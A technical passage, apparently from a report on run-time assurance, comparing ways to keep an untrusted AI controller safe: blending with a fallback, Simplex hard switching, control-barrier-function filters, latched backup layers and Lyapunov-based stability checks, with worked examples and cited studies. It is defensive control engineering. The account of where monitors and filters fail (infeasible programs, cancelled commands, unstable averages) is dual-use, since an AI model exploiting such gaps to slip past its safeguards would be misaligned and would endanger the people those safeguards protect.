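Ramakrishna and colleagues applied learned weights to a Simplex system on their small car. They used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of how good each action is in each state. A state consisted of the two weights, the car's speed and the steering angles that the two controllers proposed. At each step, the system could raise, lower or keep the network's weight, and do the same with the car's speed, which made nine possible actions. The weights changed by 0.05 at a time.

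The reward was the car's speed multiplied by (1 − t), where t measured how far the car had strayed. If the lane follower saw both lane lines, t was 0 and the car earned the full reward. If it saw only one, t was 0.5, which halved the reward. If it saw neither, the car received a large penalty. After each action a in state s, which led to a reward r and a new state s′, the car updated its table:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + 0.1·[r + 0.4·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

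where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. Each training run began with equal weights and lasted 1,000 steps. Five runs were enough for this small track. With fewer, the car sometimes met states it had never explored and drove off.

The learned weights depended on the part of the track:

| Part of the track | Weight of the neural network | Weight of the lane follower (w) |
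|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Approaching a curve | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| In a curve | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The team then drove ten laps with each controller alone and with the blend, at speeds from 0.25 to 0.65 metres per second. They report that the blend left the track 60% less often than the network alone and reached a speed of about 0.4 metres per second. At 0.65 metres per second, the blend left the track three times. The learned weights did better at that speed than constant weights of 0.80 and 0.20, which the team had found by trial and error and applied only when the two controllers disagreed strongly.

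Blending lengthened the control cycle to about 130 milliseconds, from 80 for either controller alone. The team calculates the car's maximum speed by dividing a safe distance of 0.09 metres by the length of the cycle, so the longer cycle lowers the limit from about 1.1 to 0.7 metres per second. Most of the delay comes from running two controllers, since the version with constant weights already took 120 milliseconds. A Simplex system that keeps its fallback running in the background would also have much of this delay. The extra computation overheated the car's computer. When the team moved some of it to a nearby machine over Wi-Fi, the average speed fell from 0.42 to 0.34 metres per second.

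The study compared the blends with each controller alone, not with a hard-switching Simplex system, so it cannot show that blending is better than switching. Ramakrishna and colleagues also restrict the method to soft constraints, which a system may break at a penalty, such as staying on a track made of tarpaulins. They do not intend it for constraints like avoiding pedestrians.

Other details make the 60% figure hard to interpret. The test laps were on a track where the car had learned its weights. The learned rule controlled speed as well as steering, so some of the improvement may come from slowing down at the right moments. The lane follower was a weak fallback at most of the speeds tested.

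The learned weights also gave the lane follower little power to prevent an accident. The two steering angles can differ by at most 60°, so with w = 0.2 the lane follower can change the steering by at most 12°. Apart from its stop signal, it never took over, so it acted more as a second contributor to the steering than as a safe fallback.

### Blending with a safety proof

Blending can guarantee safety if the fallback's weight reaches 1 in time. Singletary, Swann and colleagues built such a system to keep a drone inside an invisible fence (*Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, 2022). The untrusted controller is the human pilot. The fallback stops the drone and, if it is close to the fence, moves it back inside.

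The monitor simulates what would happen if the fallback took over immediately. Let h be a number that is positive inside the fence, zero on it and negative outside, and let h_B be a number that is positive once the drone has almost stopped. The margin H(x) is the lowest value that h reaches during the simulated recovery, or the value of h_B at the end if that is lower. A state with H(x) ≥ 0 lies in the recoverable region, because the fallback can stop the drone in time. The fallback's weight is

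w = exp(−β·H(x)),

where β sets how quickly the weight falls as the margin grows. With β = 1, the fallback's share is 5% at a margin of 3, 37% at a margin of 1, 90% at 0.1 and 100% at zero.

The drone moves continuously, so it cannot leave the recoverable region without first reaching the edge, where H(x) = 0. At the edge, w = 1, so the drone executes only the fallback's action. By definition, the fallback keeps the drone safe when it starts from any state in the region, including those on the edge, so the drone never leaves the region.

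The proof would fail if the designers had capped the fallback's weight at 0.8. If, at the edge, the pilot commanded 10 metres per second towards the fence and the fallback commanded a hover, the blend would still command 2 metres per second towards the fence. The weight also has to reach 1 at the edge of the recoverable region, which a fast drone meets well before the fence.

As in the Simplex architecture, the guarantee holds whatever the untrusted controller does, because its action has no influence at the edge. Safety comes from the complete takeover at the edge, while blending further inside makes the approach smoother. The proof treats time as continuous, but the real system updates its commands 400 times a second. At 104 kilometres per hour, the drone travels about 7 centimetres between updates, so the fence needs a small margin.

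The weight also has to account for speed, since a β that suits a fast approach makes the system too cautious at low speeds. Singletary and colleagues therefore divide the margin by the drone's speed towards the fence, which raises the fallback's share when the drone approaches fast. The calculation takes 0.35 milliseconds on a 10-gram microcontroller.

In an outdoor test, the pilot flew at the fence at up to 104 kilometres per hour and tried to push through it. The drone began braking 15 metres away and stopped 1.7 metres short. In another test, the pilot let the drone fall from 70 metres without sending any commands, as if the radio had failed. It reached 60 kilometres per hour and stopped 1.8 metres above the ground. In four other flights that the team plotted, the drone approached the fence two to four times each and never crossed it. The pilot's share never fell to zero, because the blend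 always slowed the drone before it reached the edge.

Blending restricts harmless movements along with dangerous ones. A pilot flying along the fence at 20 metres per second is not about to cross it, but if the fallback has a weight of 0.9 there and commands a hover, the blend commands only 2 metres per second. Singletary and colleagues accept that making the smallest safe correction instead allows faster movement along the boundary. In their pendulum simulation, however, the smallest-correction method began to oscillate at the boundary when they tuned it for a quick approach, and the blend did not.

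The fallback needs careful design too. If it only stopped the drone, a pilot who reached the edge would have almost no control left and could not fly away, so the fallback also moves the drone back inside. Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022) point out in *Safe Drone Flight with Time-Varying Backup Controllers* that the method can end in deadlock when there are several drones.

The proposed remedy is a fallback that performs a manoeuvre before it stops. A heavy lorry that can only brake has to stay far behind the car in front. If its fallback can change lanes and then brake, the lorry can follow more closely when the next lane is empty. Adding this option never shrinks the recoverable region, because the fallback can always skip the manoeuvre. A hard-switching system would benefit in the same way, since its fallback could also wait longer before taking over.

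Jansen, Cubuktepe and Topcu (2016), in *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees*, prove safety by mixing probabilities. Their example is a wheelchair that must cross a room without hitting a robotic vacuum cleaner. The person and the automatic controller each have a probability of choosing each move, and the system takes a weighted average of these probabilities. It then draws a move at random from the result, so the wheelchair always makes a move that one of the two might have chosen.

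A system that makes two choices in a row, and must keep the probability of a bad outcome to 0.21 or less, illustrates the safety calculation. The probability is 0.36 with a risky strategy and 0.16 with a safe one. Giving them equal shares at both choices makes it 0.25, which is too high. If b is the risky strategy's share, the probability is (0.4 + 0.2b)², so b can be at most 29%.

This guarantee depends on a model of how the person behaves, which Jansen and colleagues build from recorded data. If the person's behavior changes, the calculated probabilities no longer apply. The drone's guarantee needs no such model, because the fallback has full control at the edge.

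## The case for the smallest safe correction

When a pilot flies a drone along the fence, blending slows it even though that movement is safe. Advocates of the smallest safe correction would remove only the part of the command that moves the drone toward the fence. Hobbs and colleagues include this preference in their description of run time assurance, which should first keep the system safe and then stay as close as possible to the proposed action.

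*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh et al., 2025) proves that a perfect safety filter does not lower the best long-run performance a learning controller can reach. A perfect filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action unchanged. The proof holds whichever safe action the filter substitutes, so it supports leaving safe actions alone but does not show that corrections should be small.

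### Control barrier functions

To correct an action, the system needs a rule that separates safe actions from unsafe ones in the current state. Engineers usually derive this rule from a *control barrier function*, h(x), a safety margin that is positive inside a safe set of states, zero on the edge and negative outside. In every state in the set, the machine must also have some action that stops the margin from shrinking too fast.

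One could simply forbid the margin from shrinking once it reaches zero. But that rule applies only on the edge itself, which has no width, so Hobbs and colleagues consider it impractical. Forbidding the margin from ever shrinking would be too strict, since a car could then never drive towards a distant wall. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, use a condition between the two:

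ḣ ≥ −α(h),

where ḣ is the margin's rate of change and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh, with γ a positive constant. The margin may then shrink quickly when it is large, but must shrink more and more slowly as it approaches zero. It follows that h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−γt), so a margin that starts positive stays positive. If a gust of wind pushes the machine outside the set, h is negative and the same condition requires the margin to grow, which brings the machine back.

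The next step is to turn this into a condition on the action. In many machines the action enters the equations of motion linearly:

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u.

Here f(x) describes how the state would change with no action, and g(x) describes the effect of the action. By the chain rule, the margin changes at the rate

ḣ = ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u,

where ∇h(x) is the gradient of the margin. Substituting this into the condition and moving everything except the action to the right gives

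a·u ≥ b, with a = ∇h(x)·g(x) and b = −∇h(x)·f(x) − α(h(x)).

The state is known at any moment, so a and b have known values. The vector a points in the direction that raises the margin fastest, and b is the minimum the action must contribute.

The car approaching a wall shows what this does. If the fallback brakes at 1 metre per second squared, a state at distance d and speed v is recoverable when v² ≤ 2d, so h = 2d − v² is a suitable margin. With acceleration u, the margin changes at the rate −2v(1 + u), and the condition becomes

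u ≤ γh/(2v) − 1.

At 8 metres from the wall and 3 metres per second, h is 7. With γ = 1, the car may accelerate at up to 0.17 metres per second squared. If the untrusted controller proposes 2, the smallest correction is to reduce it to 0.17, whereas the Simplex system would brake at 1. As h falls to zero, the limit falls to −1, which is full braking.

A larger γ delays the intervention and makes it more abrupt. With γ = 3, the limit in the same state is 2.5, so the proposal to accelerate at 2 passes unchanged. The Simplex monitor rejected this proposal because the monitor checked half a second ahead, whereas the barrier condition applies to a single instant. A controller that holds each command for half a second needs a smaller γ, an extra margin or faster updates.

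### Finding the nearest safe action

The system now has to solve

minimise ‖u − u_U‖² subject to a·u ≥ b.

This is a *quadratic program*, a problem of minimising a squared quantity under linear constraints. Designers can add a constraint for each further hazard and for the motors' limits. Computers solve such programs quickly. Ames and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which robots ran controllers of this type 200 to 1,000 times a second.

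With a single constraint and no limits on the motors, the solution has a formula:

u = u_U + max(0, (b − a·u_U)/‖a‖²)·a.

If u_U already satisfies the constraint, the second term is zero. Otherwise the formula moves the action in the direction of a, just far enough to satisfy the constraint.

Suppose a drone must stay north-east of a diagonal fence. Its margin is h = p₁ + p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are its positions east and north. Its velocity is the commanded velocity u plus a wind of (−1, −1), so the margin changes at the rate u₁ + u₂ − 2. If h = 1 and γ = 1, the condition is u₁ + u₂ ≥ 1, so a = (1, 1) and b = 1.

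The untrusted controller proposes flying west, u_U = (−1, 0). This gives a·u_U = −1, 2 short of what the constraint requires. Since ‖a‖² = 2, the formula adds 1 × (1, 1), and the drone executes (0, 1).

The trusted fallback would execute u_T = (2, 1). A blend of the two actions satisfies the constraint when

a·u_U + w·(a·u_T − a·u_U) ≥ b,

so the smallest sufficient blending weight is

w = (b − a·u_U)/(a·u_T − a·u_U).

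Here w = (1 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5, and the blend is (0.5, 0.5).

| Method | Executed action | a·u | Distance from the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| Smallest safe correction | (0, 1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| Smallest sufficient blend | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1.58 |
| Hard switching | (2, 1) | 3 | 3.16 |

### Why blending usually changes the action more

The correction and the blend both end exactly on the edge of the permitted actions. The correction takes the shortest path there, while the blend can only move along the straight line from u_U to u_T. If θ is the angle between that line and a, the blend has to move 1/cos θ times as far as the correction.

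In the example this adds only 12%, because the fallback's action lies in roughly the right direction. If the fallback's action were (6, −3) instead, the weight would still be 0.5, but the blend would be (2.5, −1.5). That is 3.81 from the proposal, nearly three times as far as the smallest correction.

van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs*, propose the smallest sufficient weight as a compromise between the two methods. Their system simulates the fallback's recovery from the current state and derives one constraint from each moment along it. It calculates the weight that each constraint requires and uses the largest. A sufficient weight always exists in the recoverable region, given a suitable α, because w = 1 satisfies every constraint. The blend also stays within the limits of the motors, provided that both original actions do and that the limits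 themselves form a set without gaps or dents.

They describe the restriction to combinations of the two actions as the tradeoff for these benefits. A separate weight for each component would let the system search the whole rectangle between the two actions, which in the drone example contains (0, 1). But they have no simple formula for this case, so the computer would again have to solve an optimization problem.

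Blending can work as well as the smallest safe correction. Van Wijk and colleagues simulated an object moving along a line, much like the car, with an untrusted controller that always accelerated fully and a fallback that always braked fully. Every possible acceleration is a blend of those two, so the two methods gave the same result.

The same simulation, and another of an aircraft flying at 200 metres per second beside a no-fly boundary, also included a blend whose weight followed a hand-tuned exponential curve, as in Singletary and colleagues' drone system. That blend oscillated at the boundary, while the other two methods did not. Singletary and colleagues saw the reverse on their pendulum, so oscillation seems to depend heavily on tuning and the machine.

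Blending with the smallest sufficient weight took less computation than solving the quadratic program. For the aircraft, the computer had to integrate 24 differential equations at every step instead of 72.

Which correction is smallest depends on the units, because a steering angle in degrees and a speed in metres per second have no natural common scale. If designers count a degree as a larger change, the program will correct the speed more and the steering less.

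The program also minimizes the correction only at each moment, which may not be best for the whole journey. If a robot drives straight at a pillar with its goal directly behind the pillar, the program removes more and more of the forward command but adds nothing sideways, so the robot comes to rest in front of the pillar. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such unwanted resting points, along with endless loops and paths that wander off without limit.

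### What the method needs

The method needs a model of the machine, because f and g appear in the constraint. If the model is inaccurate, a and b are wrong, and the correction, which leaves no margin, stops at the wrong place. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) analyses how well the guarantee holds when the real equations of motion differ from the model, and gives conditions under which the corrected action changes continuously with the state.

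The barrier function is harder to obtain. Hobbs and colleagues require that satisfying the constraint keeps the system in the safe set, and that the machine can satisfy it from every state in that set. They call finding a large set with these properties the key challenge. The car's distance from the wall does not meet these requirements, though it seems an obvious margin to use. Its rate of change is −v, which does not contain the acceleration, so the vector a is zero and the constraint does not limit the car's acceleration.

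Engineers can work around this by applying the barrier condition twice, which makes h a *high-order* control barrier function. For the car, the first condition is v ≤ γd. The second limits how fast the gap between γd and v may shrink, and it does contain the acceleration:

u ≤ γ²d − 2γv.

Software can handle much of the algebra. Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs (2022), in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation*, describe a toolkit that calculates the derivatives automatically. They used it to simulate five spacecraft inspecting a sixth, each with its own filter and ten constraints covering collisions, speed and pointing at the Sun. A laptop-class processor simulated 2,000 seconds of flight in 1.43 seconds on average. The designer still had to supply the model and the safety constraints.

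### When the program has no solution

The high-order condition does not account for how hard the car can brake. Suppose the car starts 8 metres from the wall at 3 metres per second, the untrusted controller keeps proposing to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, and γ = 1. The limit on acceleration starts at 2, so the proposal initially passes unchanged, but the limit then falls steadily. After about 0.9 seconds, the car is 5.1 metres from the wall, moving at 3.1 metres per second, and the limit drops below −1. The car cannot brake that hard, so no action satisfies every constraint.

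The car still has a safe action, since full braking would stop it in 4.7 metres. The program fails because the designer chose a poor barrier function.

Retuning the filter at this point makes things worse. Doubling γ raises the limit to about 8, and the filter again lets the car accelerate at 2. A tenth of a second later, the car needs 5.3 metres to stop and has only 4.8. *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) tests a similar repair on a simulated vehicle that must stay between two boundaries. Doubling the constant from 4 to 8 made the program solvable again, but only temporarily.

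Constraints can also conflict with each other. If the car in front requires braking at 1 or more, and the car behind requires accelerating at 1 or more, no command satisfies both, though each constraint could be met alone. *Feasibility Analysis and Constraint Selection in Optimization-Based Controllers* (2025) proposes a quick numerical test for whether all the constraints can hold together. For machines with linear equations of motion, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to certify in advance that the program will have a solution throughout a region, and how to recognise conflicts that no tuning will remove.

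A common remedy is to let the program violate constraints but penalise each violation. *Geometric Acceleration Obstacles* (2026) replaces each constraint a·u ≥ b with a·u + δ ≥ b and adds a large penalty, ρδ², to the quantity being minimised. This program always has a solution, but the solution may be unsafe. In the example with two cars, equal and very large penalties average the two incompatible constraints, much as blending might, and give an acceleration close to zero, which satisfies neither.

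### The hard switch behind the filter

A softened program cannot guarantee safety, so designers often keep a fallback for when the strict program has no solution. Hobbs and colleagues state that "a backup controller should be present" for this case. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026), which simulates a quadrotor with uncertain physical properties, switches to the backup controller if the program fails. *FastBridge* (2026) also allows this switch in fast quadrotor flight, noting that guaranteeing a solution in every safe state of a complicated machine is computationally hard.

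The safety argument is the same as for the Simplex architecture, in that the machine executes either an action that satisfies a valid constraint or the action of a verified fallback. But the switch has to happen while the machine is still in the recoverable region. In the car example, the program with γ = 1 first found no solution when the car could still stop with 0.4 metres to spare. After retuning, it kept finding solutions even when the car could no longer stop. The monitor therefore has to check separately that the fallback can still recover, rather than wait for the program to fail.

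*Backup control barrier functions* build this check into the constraints. As in van Wijk and colleagues' system, the filter simulates the fallback's recovery and allows only actions that keep such a recovery possible. With a suitable α, the fallback's action always satisfies the constraints, so the program has a solution everywhere in the recoverable region.

The smallest safe correction still depends on the quality of the fallback. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) note in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* that these filters often judge an action by whether the backup manoeuvre remains possible, even when the untrusted controller would have stayed safe by itself. A weak fallback therefore leads to unnecessary corrections.

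Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, arrange the methods in layers:

| Layer | What acts | When control returns |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | The untrusted controller | It has control by default |
| Plan B | A filter that corrects or replaces unsafe actions | As soon as the proposed action is safe |
| Plan C | A backup controller | When the system meets a set condition |
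| Plan D | An emergency mode that prevents complete loss | When the system meets a set condition |

Plan B is *unlatched*, meaning it can intervene in one step and withdraw in the next. Plans C and D are *latched*, so once they take over, they stay in control until the release condition holds. That condition can be a dwell time or a particular state of the machine, and Hobbs and colleagues also mention approval from a human operator.

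In the docking design, Plan C steers the approaching spacecraft into an elliptical path around its target, where it can remain without using fuel. Plan D could be the spacecraft's safe mode. The docking simulations compared four versions of Plan B and did not test the handover to Plan C.

The system moves from Plan B to Plan C if the filter is insufficient or a fault undermines its guarantee. An operator can also switch to Plan C to pause the mission and investigate odd behaviour. Latching matters in these cases because the filter is in doubt. If control returned as soon as the program found a solution again, the system would be relying on the component that had just failed.

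Ravaioli and colleagues' toolkit offers another way to stack filters. Each filter can change the output of the one before it, and later filters have higher priority. A designer could put a quadratic program first and a hard switch last, so that the switch checks the corrected action before the machine executes it.

Extra safety layers help only if the fault that disables one does not disable the next. The F-16's ground-collision system relies on the aircraft's navigation data, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that a navigation failure could make the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. Its designers therefore prevent the automatic manoeuvre from starting when a supporting subsystem has failed, which leaves the pilot without that protection.

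## Whether a mixture of safe actions is safe

The first difference between blending and hard switching is that a blend almost always executes an action between the two controllers' proposals, which a switch never does. How dangerous that is depends on the shape of the set of safe actions.

### When averaging is safe

A set is *convex* if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A filled circle is convex, but a ring is not, because a line across it passes through the hole. Every blend (1 − w)·u_U + w·u_T lies on the straight line between u_U and u_T. So if the safe actions form a convex set and both proposals belong to it, every blend is safe.

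The linear constraints that come from control barrier functions always give a convex set. If u_U and u_T both satisfy a·u ≥ b, then their blend satisfies

a·u = (1 − w)(a·u_U) + w(a·u_T) ≥ (1 − w)b + wb = b.

The same calculation works for each further constraint, so the blend satisfies all of them.

A monitor has little reason to intervene when both actions are safe. Convexity also helps when u_U is unsafe and only u_T is safe. If some blend is safe, every blend between it and u_T is also safe, so giving the fallback more weight never makes a safe action unsafe. A designer who is unsure of the right weight can therefore choose a higher one. For the small car in the bend, with proposals of 10° and 30° and a safe range from 16° to 30°, any weight of 0.3 or more gives a safe steering angle.

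Component-wise mixing has no such guarantee. A lorry may be able to take a sharp turn slowly, a gentle turn fast, or any combination on the line between the two, but component-wise mixing could combine the sharp turn with the high speed.

The commands a machine accepts can form a convex set even when the safe ones do not. Cao and colleagues assume that the allowed actions form a convex set, for example because each command has a minimum and a maximum, and conclude that a blend of two valid actions is valid. This shows that the machine can carry out the blend, but not that the blend is safe. A car can steer to any angle between −30° and 30°, but a tree in the road can make some angles between two safe ones dangerous.

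### An obstacle in the middle

Suppose an obstacle covers the road from −1 metre (left of centre) to +1 metre (right of centre). The untrusted controller would pass it at −1.5 metres and the fallback at +1.5. A vehicle that averages the two routes passes at

−1.5(1 − w) + 1.5w = 3w − 1.5.

This lies between −1 and +1 for every weight between 1/6 and 5/6, so two-thirds of possible weights cause a collision. The calculation treats the vehicle as a point. If the vehicle is 0.6 metres wide, every weight between 1/15 and 14/15 causes a collision.

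Giving the fallback more weight can now make the vehicle less safe. With w = 0.1, a point-sized vehicle passes safely at −1.2 metres, but with w = 0.3 it hits the obstacle at −0.6. A weight that rises gradually from 0 to 1 must pass through the dangerous range, and the vehicle is safe only if it finishes crossing the road before it reaches the obstacle. Controllers that replan may avoid this problem, since the fallback may also steer left if the vehicle is already well to the left. But with equal weights and the vehicle in the centre of the road, replanning gives neither controller a reason to switch sides.

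The smallest safe correction can change abruptly here. If the proposed route drifts from just left of centre to just right, the nearest safe route jumps from −1 metre to +1 metre.

A control barrier function turns even a round obstacle into one linear constraint on the vehicle's velocity, which limits how fast the vehicle may approach. The set of allowed velocities then has no hole, so if both proposals satisfy the constraint at every moment, their average does too, and the vehicle does not crash. But the leftward and rightward parts of the two commands cancel out, so the vehicle slows to a stop in front of the obstacle.

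### Planning over both parties' intentions

Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, analyses this failure for a person and a robot who share control, as on a motorised wheelchair in a crowd. He starts with a joint probability distribution over the person's intended path h, the robot's path f and the paths c of everyone nearby:

p(h, f, c) ∝ ψ(h, f)·p(h)·p(f, c).

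The factor ψ measures how well the robot's path agrees with the person's. Trautman uses exp(−(h − f)²/(2γ)), where a small γ keeps the robot's path close to the person's. The system looks for the most probable combination of all three and executes the robot's part.

Ordinary blending is a special case. Suppose the system takes the person's input literally, as a single path h₀, and the robot considers only one path f₀, with a bell-shaped spread of variance s around it. The most probable path is then

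f = (s·h₀ + γ·f₀)/(s + γ),

which is a weighted average. It has the same form as the rule for averaging out two controllers' random errors, with γ and s as the two variances.

The robot has two good paths at the obstacle. Trautman proves that when either party's distribution over paths has several peaks, blending is in general not the best compromise between safety, efficiency and agreement, however one defines agreement. He allows for an exception when the two parties' preferred paths are close together.

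In an invented example, the person wants to pass at −1.5 metres. The robot gives its right-hand path, at +1.5, a probability of 0.6 and its left-hand path, at −1.5, a probability of 0.4. With γ = 1 and very narrow peaks, the right-hand path scores 0.6 × exp(−4.5), or about 0.007, and the left-hand path scores 0.4. The joint planner therefore goes left, as the person wanted. A blend would instead combine the person's left-hand path with the robot's preferred path on the right. Equal weights would cause a crash, a high weight for the robot would override the person's safe choice, and a high weight for the person would give them no help.

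The obvious fix is a collision guard that ignores unsafe human input. In *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, Trautman accepts that a guard would stop a startled driver from jerking the wheel into oncoming traffic, but argues that it would also leave a car stuck trying to merge into heavy traffic. The driver may have spotted a gap, perhaps by making eye contact with another driver, while the car detects no safe route and keeps overriding the attempt. Trautman criticises switching on similar grounds, because it also has to choose between the two parties when one would go left and the other right.

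These are thought experiments, and Trautman notes that he ran no experiments for the 2015 paper. His objection to overriding people also carries less weight when the one overridden is an untrusted AI. A designer may accept that a car loses time by waiting too long at a junction.

His alternative also becomes a different kind of method when an untrusted controller replaces the person. The joint plan is safe because the robot's model gives almost no probability to unsafe paths, so the untrusted controller would influence only which safe path the system takes. This resembles the smallest safe correction, applied to whole routes. The method requires a trusted system that can find several safe routes through a crowd, and such a system is not the simple fallback that engineers know how to verify.

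### An automated search for failures

*A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020) tested Trautman's prediction in simulation. A robot arm had to reach an object with an obstacle in the way. The paper compared policy blending, with the robot's share fixed at 0.6, with hindsight optimization, in which the robot's own policy chooses every movement and uses the person's commands only as evidence of what the person wants.

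Random tests tend to produce many similar scenarios, so the team used MAP-Elites, an algorithm that searches for varied ones. It keeps an archive divided into cells. A scenario's cell depended on the sideways distance between the object and the obstacle, how far the simulated person's input strayed from the ideal path, and whether the arm hit the obstacle. The algorithm made small changes to scenarios already in the archive, simulated the results and kept the slowest scenario for each cell. It tried 20,000 scenarios in a single run.

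The search filled 69% of the archive's cells for policy blending and 47% for hindsight optimization. A cell counts as filled if it contains at least one scenario, regardless of how many the search found or whether any involved a collision, so these percentages are not failure rates.

The figures still give a minimum for how many of policy blending's cells were collisions, because half of the archive's cells were for scenarios that ended in one. A method that never collided could fill at most 50% of the archive. Policy blending filled 69%, so at least 19 percentage points of that were collision cells. Hindsight optimization left the collision half nearly empty, and Fontaine and Nikolaidis attribute the few exceptions to delays in the simulator.

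Some of the blending collisions happened even though the simulated person steered almost perfectly. The person's and the robot's inputs were each collision-free but pointed to opposite sides of the obstacle, as in Trautman's analysis. Others happened because the person's input was very noisy. Blending was also slower in the scenarios without collisions, averaging 7.95 seconds against 6.70, partly because opposed commands cancelled out. These averages cover the slowest scenario in each cell, so they do not describe typical performance.

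The test shows that a constant weight is dangerous near obstacles. It did not cover hard switching or blends whose weight rises to 1 in time. Hindsight optimization also has faults. When the object was directly behind the obstacle, the arm sometimes moved back and forth until time ran out. In another test, with two bottles in a line, the arm stopped at the nearer bottle although the simulated person was steering almost perfectly towards the farther one.

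### Stable controllers with an unstable average

Mixing can also cause trouble gradually, in a machine with no obstacle near it. Let x₁ and x₂ be two errors that a controller should bring to zero. Suppose that they change at the rate ẋ = A_U·x under the untrusted controller and ẋ = A_T·x under the fallback, where

A_U = [[−1, 10], [0, −1]] and A_T = [[−1, 0], [10, −1]].

The eigenvalues of such a matrix are the rates at which errors grow or, if negative, shrink. Both matrices have −1 as their only eigenvalue, so either controller alone brings every error to zero.

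Under each controller, one error temporarily increases the other. With the untrusted controller, x₂ drives up x₁: if x₂ starts at 1 and x₁ at 0, x₁ rises to 3.7 before dying away. With the fallback, x₁ drives up x₂ in the same way. A blend has both effects at once, so the errors amplify each other.

If the machine responds linearly to its commands, averaging the commands averages the matrices. With equal weights, the result is [[−1, 5], [5, −1]], whose eigenvalues are 4 and −6. Because of the positive one, two equal errors grow about 55-fold every second. For any weight w, the eigenvalues are

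−1 ± 10·√(w(1 − w)),

and the larger one is positive for every w between about 0.01 and 0.99.

Hard switching has the same problem if the switches come fast enough. If the controllers alternate every τ seconds, multiplying together the effects of one turn from each controller gives a long-run growth rate of arsinh(5τ)/τ − 1, where arsinh is the inverse hyperbolic sine.

| Length of each turn (seconds) | Growth rate of the error (per second) |
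|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.00 |
| 0.1 | 3.81 |
| 0.5 | 2.29 |
| 1 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | −0.08 |

As the turns get shorter, the rate approaches 4, the same as for the equal blend. Chattering therefore has the same fault as the blend, and so does a random mixture that draws a new controller many times a second. With turns longer than about 3.6 seconds, each controller has time to undo the growth it causes, and the errors shrink.

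A minimum dwell time can therefore remedy instability caused by switching, but not instability caused by a constant blend. *Convergence Rate of Nonlinear Switched Systems* (2015) gives another example of a machine that is stable when switches are far enough apart but not under every switching pattern, because the equal average of its two modes is not stable. More generally, according to *On continuation and convex Lyapunov functions* (2023), a machine can be stable under arbitrary switching only if every average of its controllers is stable.

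Fast switching between unstable systems can also be stable if their average is stable. The matrices diag(1, −3) and diag(−3, 1) are each unstable, but their average shrinks every error at a rate of 1. *Sufficient Conditions for Fast Switching Synchronization in Time Varying Network Topologies* uses this effect to stabilise networks whose separate configurations are all unstable.

### One energy function for both controllers

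Engineers can rule out the problem for both methods if they find a *common Lyapunov function*. This is a quantity V(x), rather like energy, that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and falls under either controller. Liberzon (2023), in *Commutation relations and stability of switched systems*, states the condition as

∇V·f_U(x) ≤ −W(x) and ∇V·f_T(x) ≤ −W(x),

where f_U and f_T are the machine's motions under the two controllers and W(x) is positive away from the target. However often control changes hands, V keeps falling. For a blend, V changes at the rate

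(1 − w)·∇V·f_U(x) + w·∇V·f_T(x) ≤ −W(x),

so it falls at least as fast, even if w varies. If all states with V below some level are safe, a machine that starts among them stays among them.

If we replace each 10 in the matrices of the two-error example with a number k, the sum x₁² + x₂² falls under both controllers exactly when k is below 2. The equal blend has eigenvalues −1 ± k/2, so it is also stable exactly when k is below 2.

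For linear machines, software can search efficiently for a quadratic V. Liberzon warns that a failed search does not prove that switching is unstable, because some pairs of controllers are stable under all switching but have no common quadratic V. There is no systematic method for finding other kinds of V.

Digital controllers act in steps, which adds a complication. *SOS-Convex Lyapunov Functions and Stability of Difference Inclusions* (2018) gives a nonlinear example in which V falls at every step under each of two rules, yet the system that allows mixtures of them is unstable. V is not convex in that example, so averaging two states with low V can produce a state with higher V. For instance, if the states with low V form a star, the two rules can lead to states at the tips of neighbouring arms, while the average of those states lies in the gap between the arms, where V is higher.

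This remedy is of limited use for an untrusted AI. Engineers would have to show that V decreases under the untrusted controller, and if they could, they would have much less reason to distrust it. The two controllers must also have the same target. A learned driver heading for its destination and a fallback that pulls over have different targets, so no single V can decrease all the way to both.

### Checking the mixture before executing it

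A safety proof for blending does not need convexity. The proof for Singletary and colleagues' drone requires only that the fallback has full control at the edge of the recoverable region. Such a blend might head straight for the middle of an obstacle, but the fallback would take over in time to prevent a crash. Blending would still have created an emergency that neither controller would have caused alone.

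*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* describes flight tests of this design on a modified F-16 in September 2024, with pilots who deliberately tried to break the limits. The aircraft completed all 14 test points, but when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, it bounced gently up and down as the blending weight fluctuated. The team could have reduced this by giving the backup more control near the limit, but chose to preserve the pilot's authority. The similar blend in the aircraft simulation by van Wijk and colleagues oscillated because its weight jumped between 0 and 1, so it was in effect chattering.

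A more general answer is to check the mixed action before executing it, just as a Simplex monitor checks the untrusted action. If the fallback takes over whenever the blend fails the check, the shape of the safe set no longer affects safety, though it still affects how well the machine performs. The table shows where a vehicle would pass the obstacle for three proposals. The fallback always passes at +1.5 metres, and routes at exactly −1 and +1 count as safe.

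| Method | Proposal −1.5 | Proposal −0.9 | Proposal +0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
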